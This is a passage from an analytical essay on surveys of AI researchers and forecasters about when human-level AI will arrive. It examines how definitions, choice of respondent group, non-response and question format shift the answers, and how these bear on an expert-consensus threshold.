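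*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* offers several possible explanations for the gap without choosing between them. Each predicts different results for surveys that nobody has yet run, so those surveys could distinguish between them.

One possible explanation for the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates is that respondents see the two as the same event and are swayed by the wording. If so, people who answered both questions side by side would notice the inconsistency and bring their dates together. Another is that respondents think a job is more than its tasks, because somebody has to decide what needs doing, in what order, and answer for the result. The gap would then remain even when people answered both questions side by side, and they could explain what a machine that does every task would still lack.

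A third explanation, which can't account for much of the gap, is that only the HLMI group was told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". If this were the cause, giving the FAOL group the same instruction would close the gap. In Adamczewski's reanalysis, the average forecast for FAOL doesn't reach 20% until 2051, so it is below 20% in 2047, when the forecast for HLMI is 50%. Let d be the probability of a major disruption before 2047. If the two events are the same, the probability of FAOL by then is at least 0.5 × (1 − d), which is below 0.2 only if d is above 60%. Respondents would have to think a major disruption to science was more likely than not within 24 years. But 68% of them thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, which doesn't suggest they were that pessimistic.

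The order of the questions is a more promising explanation for the gap. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and give a date for that too. So they had a hard case in mind when they reached the FAOL question, which the HLMI group did not. If this explains the gap, people's FAOL dates should be close to the dates they gave for the occupation they thought of, and HLMI dates should move later when people first have to name the hardest task they can think of.

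Two other results fit this explanation, though neither proves it. In 2016, as Slate Star Codex noticed, respondents rated AI research as the hardest job on the list, 80 years away, but put full automation at 125 years. They may have had an even harder job in mind that wasn't on the list. The 2023 survey also asked people how much of the progress towards human-level performance in their own research area had happened since they joined it. Extrapolating from their answers gives a median of 19 more years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. People seem to give much later dates when they look for exceptions than when they think about AI in general or their own specialty.

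### Every field, or nearly every field

If the definition contains the word "every", it makes sense to look for exceptions, because the date depends on the hardest case. Suppose an expert thinks that 20 occupations will take longest to automate, and gives each an independent 90% chance of being automatable by some year. The probability is 12% (0.9^20) that all 20 will be automatable by then, and 68% that at least 18 will be. Success in one occupation probably makes success in others more likely, which would narrow the difference. But the same expert could still give a probability below 50% if the definition requires every occupation and above 50% if it requires 90% of them.

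AI progress has been uneven enough for this to matter. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that researchers in the 2023 ESPAI expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven chosen in 2000 that each carry a million-dollar prize. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved with AI assistance three years later, in November 2026. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, that OpenAI released a month before the Riemann proof.

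The 27-year forecast for solving such a problem is also odd because the same survey's forecast for machines that could do every task was three years shorter, at 24 years. The two can just about be reconciled, since a machine could be better than human mathematicians without solving a problem that had defeated them all. But they suggest that few respondents were thinking of the hardest parts of mathematics when they read "every task".

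AI has progressed more slowly at physical work. In a March 2025 review of the field, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a scientific society, stated that nobody could yet build a robot or other embodied system with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks. One reason it gave is that text leaves out the everyday knowledge people get from acting in the world.

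Driving is an in-between case. *Fortune* reported in November 2026 that Waymo's driverless cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, by the company's own analysis. That same month, California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure. They look safer than a typical driver on city streets, but a human taxi driver who couldn't use the freeway couldn't do the whole job.

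A system that can prove famous theorems but can't install a kitchen meets none of the four definitions. LEAP's comes closest to leaving out manual work, but it still requires the system to excel in every office job, not only mathematics. Some researchers prefer to define the milestone by a single field. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which surveyed AI professionals, defined AGI as AI that is "better at STEM research than the best human scientists", whatever else it can do. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use an even narrower milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", which is reached roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In November 2026 they thought this was likely to happen in 2027.

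Definitions like these suit anyone who is mainly worried about AI speeding up its own development, because that doesn't depend on robots that can install kitchens. But they describe a different event from human-level AI in every field, which an expert could expect much later even while expecting a superhuman AI researcher next year.

Suppose a system is better than people at every occupation except one, say nursing. FAOL has not arrived, and neither has HLMI, since nursing must involve at least one task that people still do better. The system easily meets Müller and Bostrom's definition. Whether it meets LEAP's depends on whether nursing is "primarily non-physical". Someone could also argue that nursing is an exception only because patients prefer a human nurse, and AI Impacts' instruction to ignore the advantages of being human might then remove the exception.

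For most purposes, a world where AI matched people in every field except nursing would call for the same preparations as one without that exception, so there would be no use in a rule that waited for nursing too. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, took a more practical approach when an interviewer asked him in the early 2010s to date human-level AI. He said human intelligence has too many parts for a single date, and instead gave a 50% chance that by 2050 AI would do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people.

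His version is easier to answer, but a system with no physical ability could pass the 80% threshold if enough jobs are done at desks. His version also leaves unclear whether a rare job counts as much as a common one, a problem Müller and Bostrom noticed in their own.

### What "learning system" adds

The rule refers to "a learning system", and Müller and Bostrom's definition also requires one system to do all the work, as LEAP's does. HLMI and FAOL refer to "machines", so a thousand separate products, each able to do one job, would be enough. Those products could replace workers in today's jobs, but they couldn't take on a new job, as a single system with the same range probably could. Advance warning of the single system is therefore more important.

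It is no longer obvious what counts as one system, because an AI agent may use a calculator, a search engine, a proof checker and a dozen copies of itself. A workable test is whether a user can hand over any of the jobs without choosing which program should do it.

The word "learning" could also restrict the kind of AI that counts. In the survey for its 2025 report, AAAI asked how much of a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic AI, meaning programs that apply explicit rules and logic. About 62% of those who answered said at least half. If they are right, the first human-level system may rely on handwritten rules as much as on learning. An expert who expected such a system within four years might have to answer no to a question about a learning system, so the threshold could go unmet because of the question's wording.

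In a much better-known result from the same survey, AAAI found that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The survey had 475 participants, about a fifth of them students and two thirds mainly in academia. But participants chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI, so the 76% is probably a share of fewer than 475 people.

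The question behind the 76% figure was about a method and didn't mention a date, though people often cite the figure as evidence that AGI is far off. A researcher who thinks scaling will fail but a new method will succeed within three years belongs with the 76% and would count towards a five-year threshold, while one who thinks scaling will work but take 40 years belongs with the minority and would not. All 76% could expect AGI within five years without contradicting themselves, although probably few did. "Unlikely" might also mean a 30% chance, which is high for such a consequential event.

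Journalists have narrowed the question in some reports and widened it in others. The headline of The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* refers to language models, while Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes AAAI members as doubting that neural networks alone will be enough. A researcher could easily think that language models will fall short but that some other neural network will not. The meaning of "current" also changes over time, since the approaches of early 2025 are not those of late 2026. Francesca Rossi, who led the study, raised another difficulty in an interview for IBM's *Beyond big models*: "Different people mean different things when they talk about AGI."

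### A clause for a survey

A survey question should therefore specify what the system can do and leave its design open. It should require a single system, but let that system use robots and other software. It should compare the system with workers in a past year, so that the standard doesn't change. "Matching people" suggests matching the median worker rather than the best one. A cost limit excludes demonstrations that are too expensive to repeat. For a warning, LEAP's limit of five times human cost is better than requiring the machine to be cheaper than a person, because an expensive system may become cheaper.

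"Every field" can be defined using the official US classification, which sorts civilian occupations into 22 major groups, including legal work, food preparation and construction. If each group counts as a field, the definition can require a system to do a high share of the jobs in every group, measured by number of workers. A system that was brilliant at mathematics but couldn't do physical work would fail in construction. Failing at a small occupation would no longer disqualify a system, but failing at a large one such as nursing still could.

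No clause will make experts agree. Whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 was about as clear as such questions get, yet Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025, one quarter of LEAP's experts gave it an 81% chance and another quarter only 30%. What a clear question does provide is an answer that can be compared from year to year, as long as nobody rewrites it. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) kept Müller and Bostrom's definition for this reason, flaws included. A survey at the end of 2026 could ask:

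> What is the probability that, by 31 December 2031, a single AI system of any design will exist that can do the jobs of at least 90% of workers in each of the 22 civilian major groups of US occupations, including physical work? The system must do each job at least as well as the median worker did in 2025, at no more than five times the cost. It may use robots and other software but no human help. It need not be on sale or in use. Ignore laws that reserve work for people, and any preference for a human simply because they are human.

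## Whose agreement counts, and what each group has said

Different groups give different dates even when the question is carefully worded. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent one questionnaire to four groups, asking when high-level machine intelligence would be 50% likely. The median answer was 2040 among people who had been to AGI conferences, 2048 among attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 among both members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. People who go to AGI conferences probably already take AGI seriously, so their earlier date is unsurprising. They also had the highest response rate, about 65%, compared with 29% for the most-cited authors.

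The choice of group can determine whether the consensus threshold is met, because some groups now expect something close to human-level AI before 2030 and others expect it around 2050. A ten-year gap between groups hardly mattered when every forecast date was decades away.

### Computer scientists at large

The rule literally refers to all computer scientists, but nobody seems to have asked the whole profession about human-level AI. Michie's 1972 poll comes closest because its 67 respondents were described as computer scientists, though they all worked in or near machine intelligence. They picked from a short list of periods, and the middle answer was 50 years, which would have put adult-level machines in about 2022. Hardly anyone chose ten years or less, so the group was far from meeting a five-year rule.

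The widest recent survey also covers only AI researchers. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a team at University College London (UCL) heard from over 4,000 of them in more than 90 countries. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 51% called AGI inevitable, but the team didn't ask when it would arrive, so the 51% can't count towards a threshold that includes a time frame. The team asked researchers what worried them most about AI, and wrote that the answers were valuable for showing how people close to the technology see its risks, rather than for predicting anything.

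A poll of the whole profession would not be hard to run. Estimating a share to within three percentage points takes about 1,070 answers from a random sample. If 15% replied, as in the 2023 ESPAI, the organisers would need to write to roughly 7,100 people, perhaps from a professional society's membership list. Paying each respondent $50, as AI Impacts did, would cost about $53,000.

It is less clear that the result would be worth having. Computer scientists outside AI have less at stake in the answer than people who build it, but they would mostly rely on the same news and products as other educated people. Many would presumably defer to colleagues in AI, in which case a government could learn the same thing sooner by asking those colleagues. Agreement among most of the profession would be more useful as common knowledge than as a forecast, because it would show that the belief had spread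 well beyond people with careers in AI.

### Authors at AI conferences

The ESPAI surveys have the most clearly defined survey population, because AI Impacts writes to everyone it can reach who published at certain venues in a given year.

| Round | Venues | Answered | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% | 2058 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |

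According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organisers of the 2023 round listed everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading conferences or in one leading journal. They found email addresses for 20,066 of these people (92%), though about 1,600 of the addresses failed. Before the main survey, they offered payment to one random group of 1,003 researchers and none to another group of the same size. They compared the response rates and decided to pay everyone.

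AI Impacts ran a fourth round in December 2024, but the 2023 answers are still the more useful ones for trying out the rule, because Adamczewski's reanalysis lists the raw responses before any curve-fitting. The table shows how far away the roughly 860 people who gave years for HLMI put each probability:

| Chance of HLMI | Earliest 15% of respondents | Median respondent | Latest 15% of respondents |
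|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 years or less | 5 years | 20 years or more |
| 50% | 7 years or less | 20 years | 50 years or more |
| 90% | 15 years or less | 50 years | 100 years or more |

If the required confidence is 10%, these researchers narrowly met a majority rule in October 2023. The median date for a 10% chance was exactly five years away, so at least half of respondents put it at five years or less. Five is a round number that many people must have chosen, so a rule requiring "less than five years" might have failed on the same answers.

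Respondents were far from a majority for five years, even if agreement requires only 50% confidence. The 15th percentile for the 50% point was seven years, so at most about 15% of them gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within five years. A majority gave it a 50% chance within 20 years, but a 90% chance only within 50 years.

Adamczewski shows that among the half of the HLMI group who gave probabilities instead, the median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance within *ten* years. That respondent could give it a 10% chance within five years only by giving no chance to the five years after that. So the majority who gave at least a 10% chance within five years existed in one half of the sample and almost certainly not in the other. The two halves agree much more closely at 50% confidence. Only about 15% of the people who gave probabilities put the chance at 50% or more within ten years,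 and even fewer could have done so within five.

Most respondents did not expect even a 10% chance of full automation of labor within five years. The median respondent thought it would take 40 years to reach a 10% chance, while the earliest 15% of respondents thought it would take ten years or less.

If the 2024 respondents met the 50% standard, their median would have had to fall from 20 years to five in 14 months. The combined HLMI forecast moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, but it started from 38 years away, and a fall of that size gets harder as the distance shrinks.

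### The 85% who didn't reply

Most of the people AI Impacts invited in 2023 never answered. Whether this matters depends on how close the vote was. Let r be the response rate, a the share of respondents who agree and b the share of non-respondents who would have agreed. The share of everyone invited who agree is

r × a + (1 − r) × b

With r and a both at 15%, this reaches one half only if b is 56%. Non-respondents would have to be almost four times as likely as respondents to expect HLMI within five years, which is hard to believe, so counting their views is very unlikely to overturn the failure at the 50% standard. It could easily overturn the pass at the 10% standard. If 55% of respondents agreed at that standard, there would be no overall majority if b were below about 49%, and a six-point difference between respondents and non-respondents is quite ordinary.

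Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part in AI Impacts' survey as the average person contacted, and women were about 66% as likely. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods argues that the low response among women can't have changed the results much, because women were only about one in ten of the people invited.

A more serious worry is that people decline to take part because of what they believe. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He objected that many were written from the viewpoint of people who fear an AI catastrophe. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take part a link for explaining why. Out of tens of thousands of people, only twelve used it, and two of them said they wanted to prevent effects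 they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down.

Researchers who work on AI safety may be especially willing to answer, which would bias the results in the opposite direction. AI Impacts estimates an upper limit on their share from a question about how much people had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% called it a particular interest. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most recipients had no strong reason to join or avoid the survey. Of those who started it, 95% finished.

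These defences are mostly about the survey's well-known figures on human extinction, and they apply only partly to dates. For example, AI Impacts shows that people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median risk as everyone else, but this doesn't establish that they gave the same dates. The question people skipped most often, at 10%, was how many years it would be until AI could do the job of an AI researcher.

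Still, ESPAI compares well with UCL's survey, its nearest rival. AI Impacts points out that the UCL survey had a 4% response rate, did not clearly explain how the team chose whom to invite, and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed answers. AI Impacts is not a neutral judge, but a low response rate and an unclear invitation list would weaken a rule that depends on what share of a defined group agrees.

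Two samples drawn in much the same way can also differ. In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, newly contacted researchers gave a date 16 years earlier than resurveyed ones. Chance may explain much of that gap, but it can also affect a rule that depends on a single survey.

### Asia and North America

The largest difference within the 2016 sample was geographical. Grace and her co-authors found that respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while those with undergraduate degrees from North America gave it the same chance within 74 years.

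Neither group's median forecast was close to five years, but the two might have fallen on opposite sides of a 10% threshold. Under the constant-hazard assumption, in which the chance of arrival is the same each year, the Asian median of 30 years implies an 11% chance within five years, and the American median of 74 years implies under 5%. In 2016, a poll of Asian researchers could therefore have triggered a cautious rule set at 10%, while a poll of American researchers, taken the same week with the same questions, would not have. Governments that each polled their own researchers would then start preparing at different times, which is a problem if the preparation has to be international.

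In 2023, people who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia again expected HLMI earlier, but they were only 84% as likely as the average person to respond, which biased the survey slightly towards later dates. If they made up 40% of the people invited, and 65% of them and 45% of everyone else agreed at some standard, true agreement would be 53%. Their lower response rate would make them only about 34% of respondents, so measured agreement would be 52%. Uneven response between regions therefore hardly matters to a worldwide poll, though the choice of region could matter a great deal to a national one.

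### A standing panel

For LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute instead puts new questions every month to people who have agreed to keep answering. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes experts from computer science, economics and technology, whose forecasts the institute compares with those of superforecasters and the public. At its launch, the panel had 339 experts, including 76 computer scientists, about as many people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who worked on policy. Computer scientists made up less than a quarter of the panel, so most of its experts could agree even if most of its computer scientists did not.

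In spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters gave nearly the same forecast as its experts: an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median year of 2047 if so, against the experts' 2050. Neither group is close to meeting the rule at 50% confidence. Even at 25% it fails among the experts. On the same condition they gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2039, which comes to 20% overall, and 2039 is eight years too late. If they spread that 20% evenly over the 13 years, about 8% would fall in the first five, just short of a 10% standard. (Multiplying two medians is only a rough guide to what the median person thinks.)

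LEAP's experts gave forecasts no earlier than those of the 2023 conference authors, which is odd because they had seen two and a half more years of progress and LEAP's definition leaves out physical work. One possible explanation is that LEAP's group includes economists and policy specialists, who may be slower than machine learning researchers to expect an AI that does every office job well. Another is that LEAP's experts were forecasting when a panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be years after it is built.

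Changes in a standing panel's answers mostly come from people changing their minds. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale whose highest level is the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the experts' average rose by 0.20 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39. A rule that needed early notice of shifting opinion would do better with a panel like this than with a survey that recruits new people each time, but the panel would need many more computer scientists.

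### People who choose themselves

Some polls cover only the people who attended an event. In 2018, organisers polled attendees of a conference on human-level AI in Prague. About 37% expected it within five to ten years, another 28% within 20, and 2% said never. The most popular answer starts at five years, where the rule's horizon ends, so almost nobody who chose it can be counted as a clear yes. Even if all 37% had meant five years, they would have been a minority, and the conference's name alone would have deterred many sceptics from attending.

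Invitations can have the same effect. In February 2026, a summit on existential security polled leaders and prominent thinkers from the AI safety community on questions including the arrival of AGI. Fifty-nine let the organisers publish their answers. One reader complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly for sharing a set of views, given them memos by central figures in the community to read beforehand, and then presented the poll as what the field's leaders believe. If that is right, agreement among the guests would be weak evidence, because the organisers selected for some of it and the memos may have added to it.

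Forecasting surveys attract enthusiasts too. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, divided the entrants to a survey about AI progress in 2025 into those who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later. For forecasts made early in 2025, that is close to a five-year rule at 50% confidence. Eli Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years, but his own median was around 2031 when he set out his differences with a forecaster who thought AGI was decades away. That median would have put him in the later group, so the experts who reject a five-year date could include people like him who expect it only slightly later.

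### A handful of full-time forecasters

Lifland has since changed his view. He belongs to the AI Futures Project, whose members work full-time on questions that most conference authors answer in a few minutes. In their November 2026 update, they put the chance of AI beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, depending on the author.

These authors come closer than any other group to meeting the rule. The five years run to November 2031, and even the most cautious author assigns a 35% probability to the first 14 months. Reaching 50% takes only another 15 points over the remaining almost four years. Their milestone concerns cognitive tasks, and for those tasks all the authors almost certainly meet a 50% standard.

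How much is such agreement worth? The authors work together, read one another's drafts and rely on much the same evidence, chiefly an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. If that estimate is wrong, they are all wrong together. Statisticians have a formula for this. When n forecasts have equally large errors, and any two of those errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the error only as much as averaging

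n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasts would. Six forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are worth 1.2 independent ones, barely more than one person.

The formula also limits how much a large survey can add, because the result approaches 1 ÷ ρ as n grows and never exceeds it. If the errors of ESPAI's 2,778 respondents had a correlation of just 0.2, which is plausible for people who read the same papers, the survey would be worth about five independent forecasters. Asking thousands of people measures very precisely what the field thinks, which an expert-consensus threshold needs, but it does much less to make the field's forecasts accurate.

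### What people inside the labs can see

Employees of the leading AI companies work with unreleased models and see internal measurements that other experts don't. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with American adults. It found that 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize by 2030. Over half of staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

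That looks very much like a majority agreeing on a date less than five years away, but it falls short of the rule in two ways. People were judging their own jobs, and we can learn little about nursing or construction from a company full of programmers and researchers. Also, an employee who thinks AI will do 80% of the work might expect it to be unable to do the other 20% for a long time. The staff's shared prediction is closer to the automation of one unusual company than to human-level AI in every field.

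Part of the gap comes from people's experience with AI. Among those who use it at work, 59% of Anthropic staff and 26% of American adults said that it cut the time for a well-suited task to a quarter or less. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and Sacher and colleagues found that the link was about equally strong in each. The staff expect more of AI than the public does, but they don't seem to have an unusual theory of how it affects the economy.

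UCL's team, by contrast, wrote that their results supported the idea that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that people further from the research tend to be more impressed by it. The two findings may not conflict, because being close to the research can mean knowing how language models fail, as an academic might, or handing half a day's work to an unreleased model, as an engineer might.

Lab employees may be optimistic because they have seen better evidence, or because they already believed AGI was near when they took the job. They also profit if the company does well, which gives them a reason to believe in it. A lab could separate the effects of evidence and recruitment by asking new employees in their first week when they expect AGI, then asking again a year later. If private evidence is responsible, their forecasts should change more than those of comparable researchers elsewhere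 over the same year. If the company attracts believers, their forecasts should already be early when they join. Outsiders can apply a similar test to published polls. High agreement among staff could be due to recruitment, but a sudden rise in agreement within a stable workforce is more likely to mean that employees have seen new evidence.

METR, an independent nonprofit that tests AI models, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too.

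This is a serious problem for any rule that polls outside experts. A professor can read METR's conclusion but can't check the reasons for it, and may sensibly discount it. Even if the hidden evidence would persuade most computer scientists who saw it, the threshold would stay unmet for as long as the company withheld it, and stronger evidence would give the company more reason to do so. Discussion among experts would not help, because the people with the facts could not share them.

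Polling insiders instead would solve the problem of missing evidence but introduce the selection problem. It might be better to pick a few dozen computer scientists at random from a conference list, let them see the redacted material under a confidentiality agreement, and publish only how many of them agree. This would address both problems. A sample of 40 could be off by 15 percentage points either way, but that is accurate enough to detect a shift in informed opinion from 15% to 60%. Companies would have to consent or be compelled by law.

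### Wanting a slowdown is not a date

Two recent expressions of concern could be mistaken for meeting the threshold. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. Of the 675 people in the 2023 ESPAI who said which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, about 35% chose a slower pace and 38% a faster one. The wording and the samples differ, but if the two results are roughly comparable, opinion has shifted a long way in three years.

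That is a change in what researchers want, which doesn't show when they expect AGI. A researcher who thinks AGI is 30 years off may want a slowdown because of fraud, surveillance or lost jobs. Another may expect AGI in three years and want it sooner for its medical benefits. Only the second researcher counts toward the threshold, and that researcher would have opposed the majority in Sandle's survey.

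The other example comes from employees of leading AI developers. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about a possible need to coordinate. The fire-alarm argument gives a threshold nearly the same purpose.

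Like the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, though, it gives neither a date nor the share of people who agree. It also reports what the companies believe, so employees could sign it even if they doubted those beliefs. The organisers could have fixed much of this by asking each signatory to estimate the probability of human-level AI within five years, then publishing the answers with each company's name and staff size.

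### The groups against the rule

The table applies a majority rule with a five-year horizon at two levels of required confidence. Each row concerns a different event, so "yes" means only that a majority agreed about the event in that row.

| Group and date | Event | Closest result | Majority at 10%? | Majority at 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie's computer scientists, 1972 | Adult human level | Middle answer 50 years | Not asked | No |
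| Prague conference, 2018 | Human-level AI | 37% chose five to ten years | Not asked | No |
| ESPAI authors who gave years, 2023 | HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 | Yes, narrowly | No, at most about 15% |
| ESPAI authors who gave probabilities, 2023 | HLMI | 10% within ten years | Almost certainly not | No |
| ESPAI authors who gave years, 2023 | FAOL | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70 | No | No |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Panel agrees AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 | Probably not | No |
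| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | Panel agrees AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 | Unclear | No |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at cognitive tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Anthropic staff, published October 2026 | AI can do 80% of their own work | Over half expect it by 2030 | Probably | Probably, if "expect" means more likely than not |

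## How wording and social pressure change the answers

Some of the answers in that table would have been different if the organisers had asked the same people the same question in another way, even with everyone answering carefully and honestly. Few experts already have a probability of human-level AI in mind, so they work one out on the spot, influenced by the wording of the question, the answer format and what they think their colleagues believe.

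### Years or probabilities

In ESPAI, half the respondents give years for set probabilities (the fixed-probability format) and half give probabilities for set years (the fixed-year format). The two formats are logically equivalent, but *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 ESPAI, reports that the format affected the answers to every forecasting question, as it had in pilot studies.

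In 2023, respondents who were asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become 50% likely gave a median answer of 20. Those who were asked how likely HLMI was within a given number of years gave median answers of 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40. The combined forecasts in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also differ, reaching 50% after 17 years in one format and 34 in the other.

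A majority rule with a 20-year horizon and 50% confidence would therefore have been met in one half of the sample but not in the other. For some milestones, the effect on a head count is very large. Adamczewski's figures for retail salespeople imply that about half of those who gave probabilities, but about 85% of those who gave years, thought machines were at least 50% likely to be able to do the job by 2043.

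In the 2023 sample, the question format didn't affect whether HLMI met a five-year threshold at 50% confidence, because both groups' estimates were too far beyond five years. The format will matter more as the estimated dates get closer. Suppose that respondents asked for a number of years eventually give a median of five, while the answers of those asked for probabilities imply ten, the same ratio as in 2023. The first group meets the threshold immediately. If nobody's predicted date changes, the second group meets it five years later, when the first group expected a 50% chance that HLMI would already have arrived, so the choice of format alone can remove all the warning the rule was meant to give.

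In the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and her co-authors wrote that they didn't know which format was more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. There is some indirect evidence for the format that produces earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had predicted slower progress than occurred. If experts usually predict dates that are too late, a format that moves their dates earlier will usually make them more accurate. But it does this by offsetting one error with another, so it would make their forecasts less accurate if they began to predict dates that were too early.

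The cause is also uncertain. The fixed-probability format may in effect require people to assume the system will arrive, since someone who expects it never to arrive has to invent an absurdly large number of years. Or people may be responding to the periods listed in the question. AI Impacts offered 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI, and a respondent may feel that the shortest period should get a low probability, whatever its length. If so, people would give the next five years a higher probability when the other periods were two and ten years than when they were 20 and 50. Organisers could test this by varying the other periods at random.

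Surveyors could also check whether individuals contradict themselves by asking each person the same questions in both formats. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes a series of surveys in which 1,147 people recruited online answered two sets of forecasting questions twice, with the formats reversed the second time. AI Impacts gives each respondent only one format to reduce confusion, so respondents have no chance to notice whether their answers would differ between formats.

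A survey for the threshold should instead ask everyone both ways, in random order. Researchers could still compare the formats cleanly by using only first answers, and anyone whose two answers conflicted could decide which one they meant. Repeating the same formats each year would also make trends easier to interpret. In 2023, even the later of the two HLMI forecasts, at 34 years, was earlier than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years, so the conclusion that expected dates had become earlier didn't depend on the format.

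### Percentages or odds

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports a far larger effect in public surveys that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability, as a percentage, that humanity would go extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, it asked respondents from the same sample to answer in the form "1 in X", after showing them ten known probabilities ranging from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median answer fell to 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

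People who see a percentage box probably think in whole numbers, so 1% feels like the lowest answer short of "impossible". People who have just read about lightning and presidents can use those examples as reference points, and the median answer was just beyond the rarest example. The institute changed the scale and added the examples at the same time, so the experiment can't separate their effects. One reader of the announcement suggested testing them separately by giving some people rare examples in percentages and others commonplace examples in odds, such as a die landing on five.

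An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would turn 5% into 1 in 15,000.

This hardly matters for a head count when the required confidence is 10% or 50%. Someone who gives human-level AI a 5% chance within five years doesn't count as agreeing, and neither does someone who gives it 1 in 15 million. But a rule that required only 1% would be unreliable, because the same people could meet it when asked for percentages and miss it when asked for odds. This is a good reason not to set the required confidence much below 10%, even if the precautions are cheap.

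Answers of exactly 50% are a bigger problem for the threshold. People often write "50%" to mean they have no idea, and a rule that requires "at least 50%" counts them as agreeing. If 46% of a panel answers above 50% and 8% answers exactly 50%, the outcome depends on whether the rule says "at least" or "more than". Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) compared an empty answer box with a visual scale from 0% to 100%. The scale reduced answers of exactly 0%, 50% and 100%, especially among people who were less comfortable with numbers, and answers on it seemed slightly more valid when checked against health behaviour and outcomes. AI researchers are comfortable with numbers, so the benefit would probably be smaller for them.

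It also helps to tell respondents what the percentages mean. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, told respondents that 50% means an event is as likely as not and 0% means it is certain never to occur. Even so, organisers should publish how many people answered exactly 50%, so that readers can see whether those answers decided the result.

### How far has your own field come?

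In an informal survey begun around 2012, the economist Robin Hanson asked AI researchers how far their own subfield had come towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years, rather than asking them for forecasts. The answers implied that a century or more remained. For example, if a subfield had come 10% of the way in 20 years, the remaining 90% would take another 180 years at the same pace.

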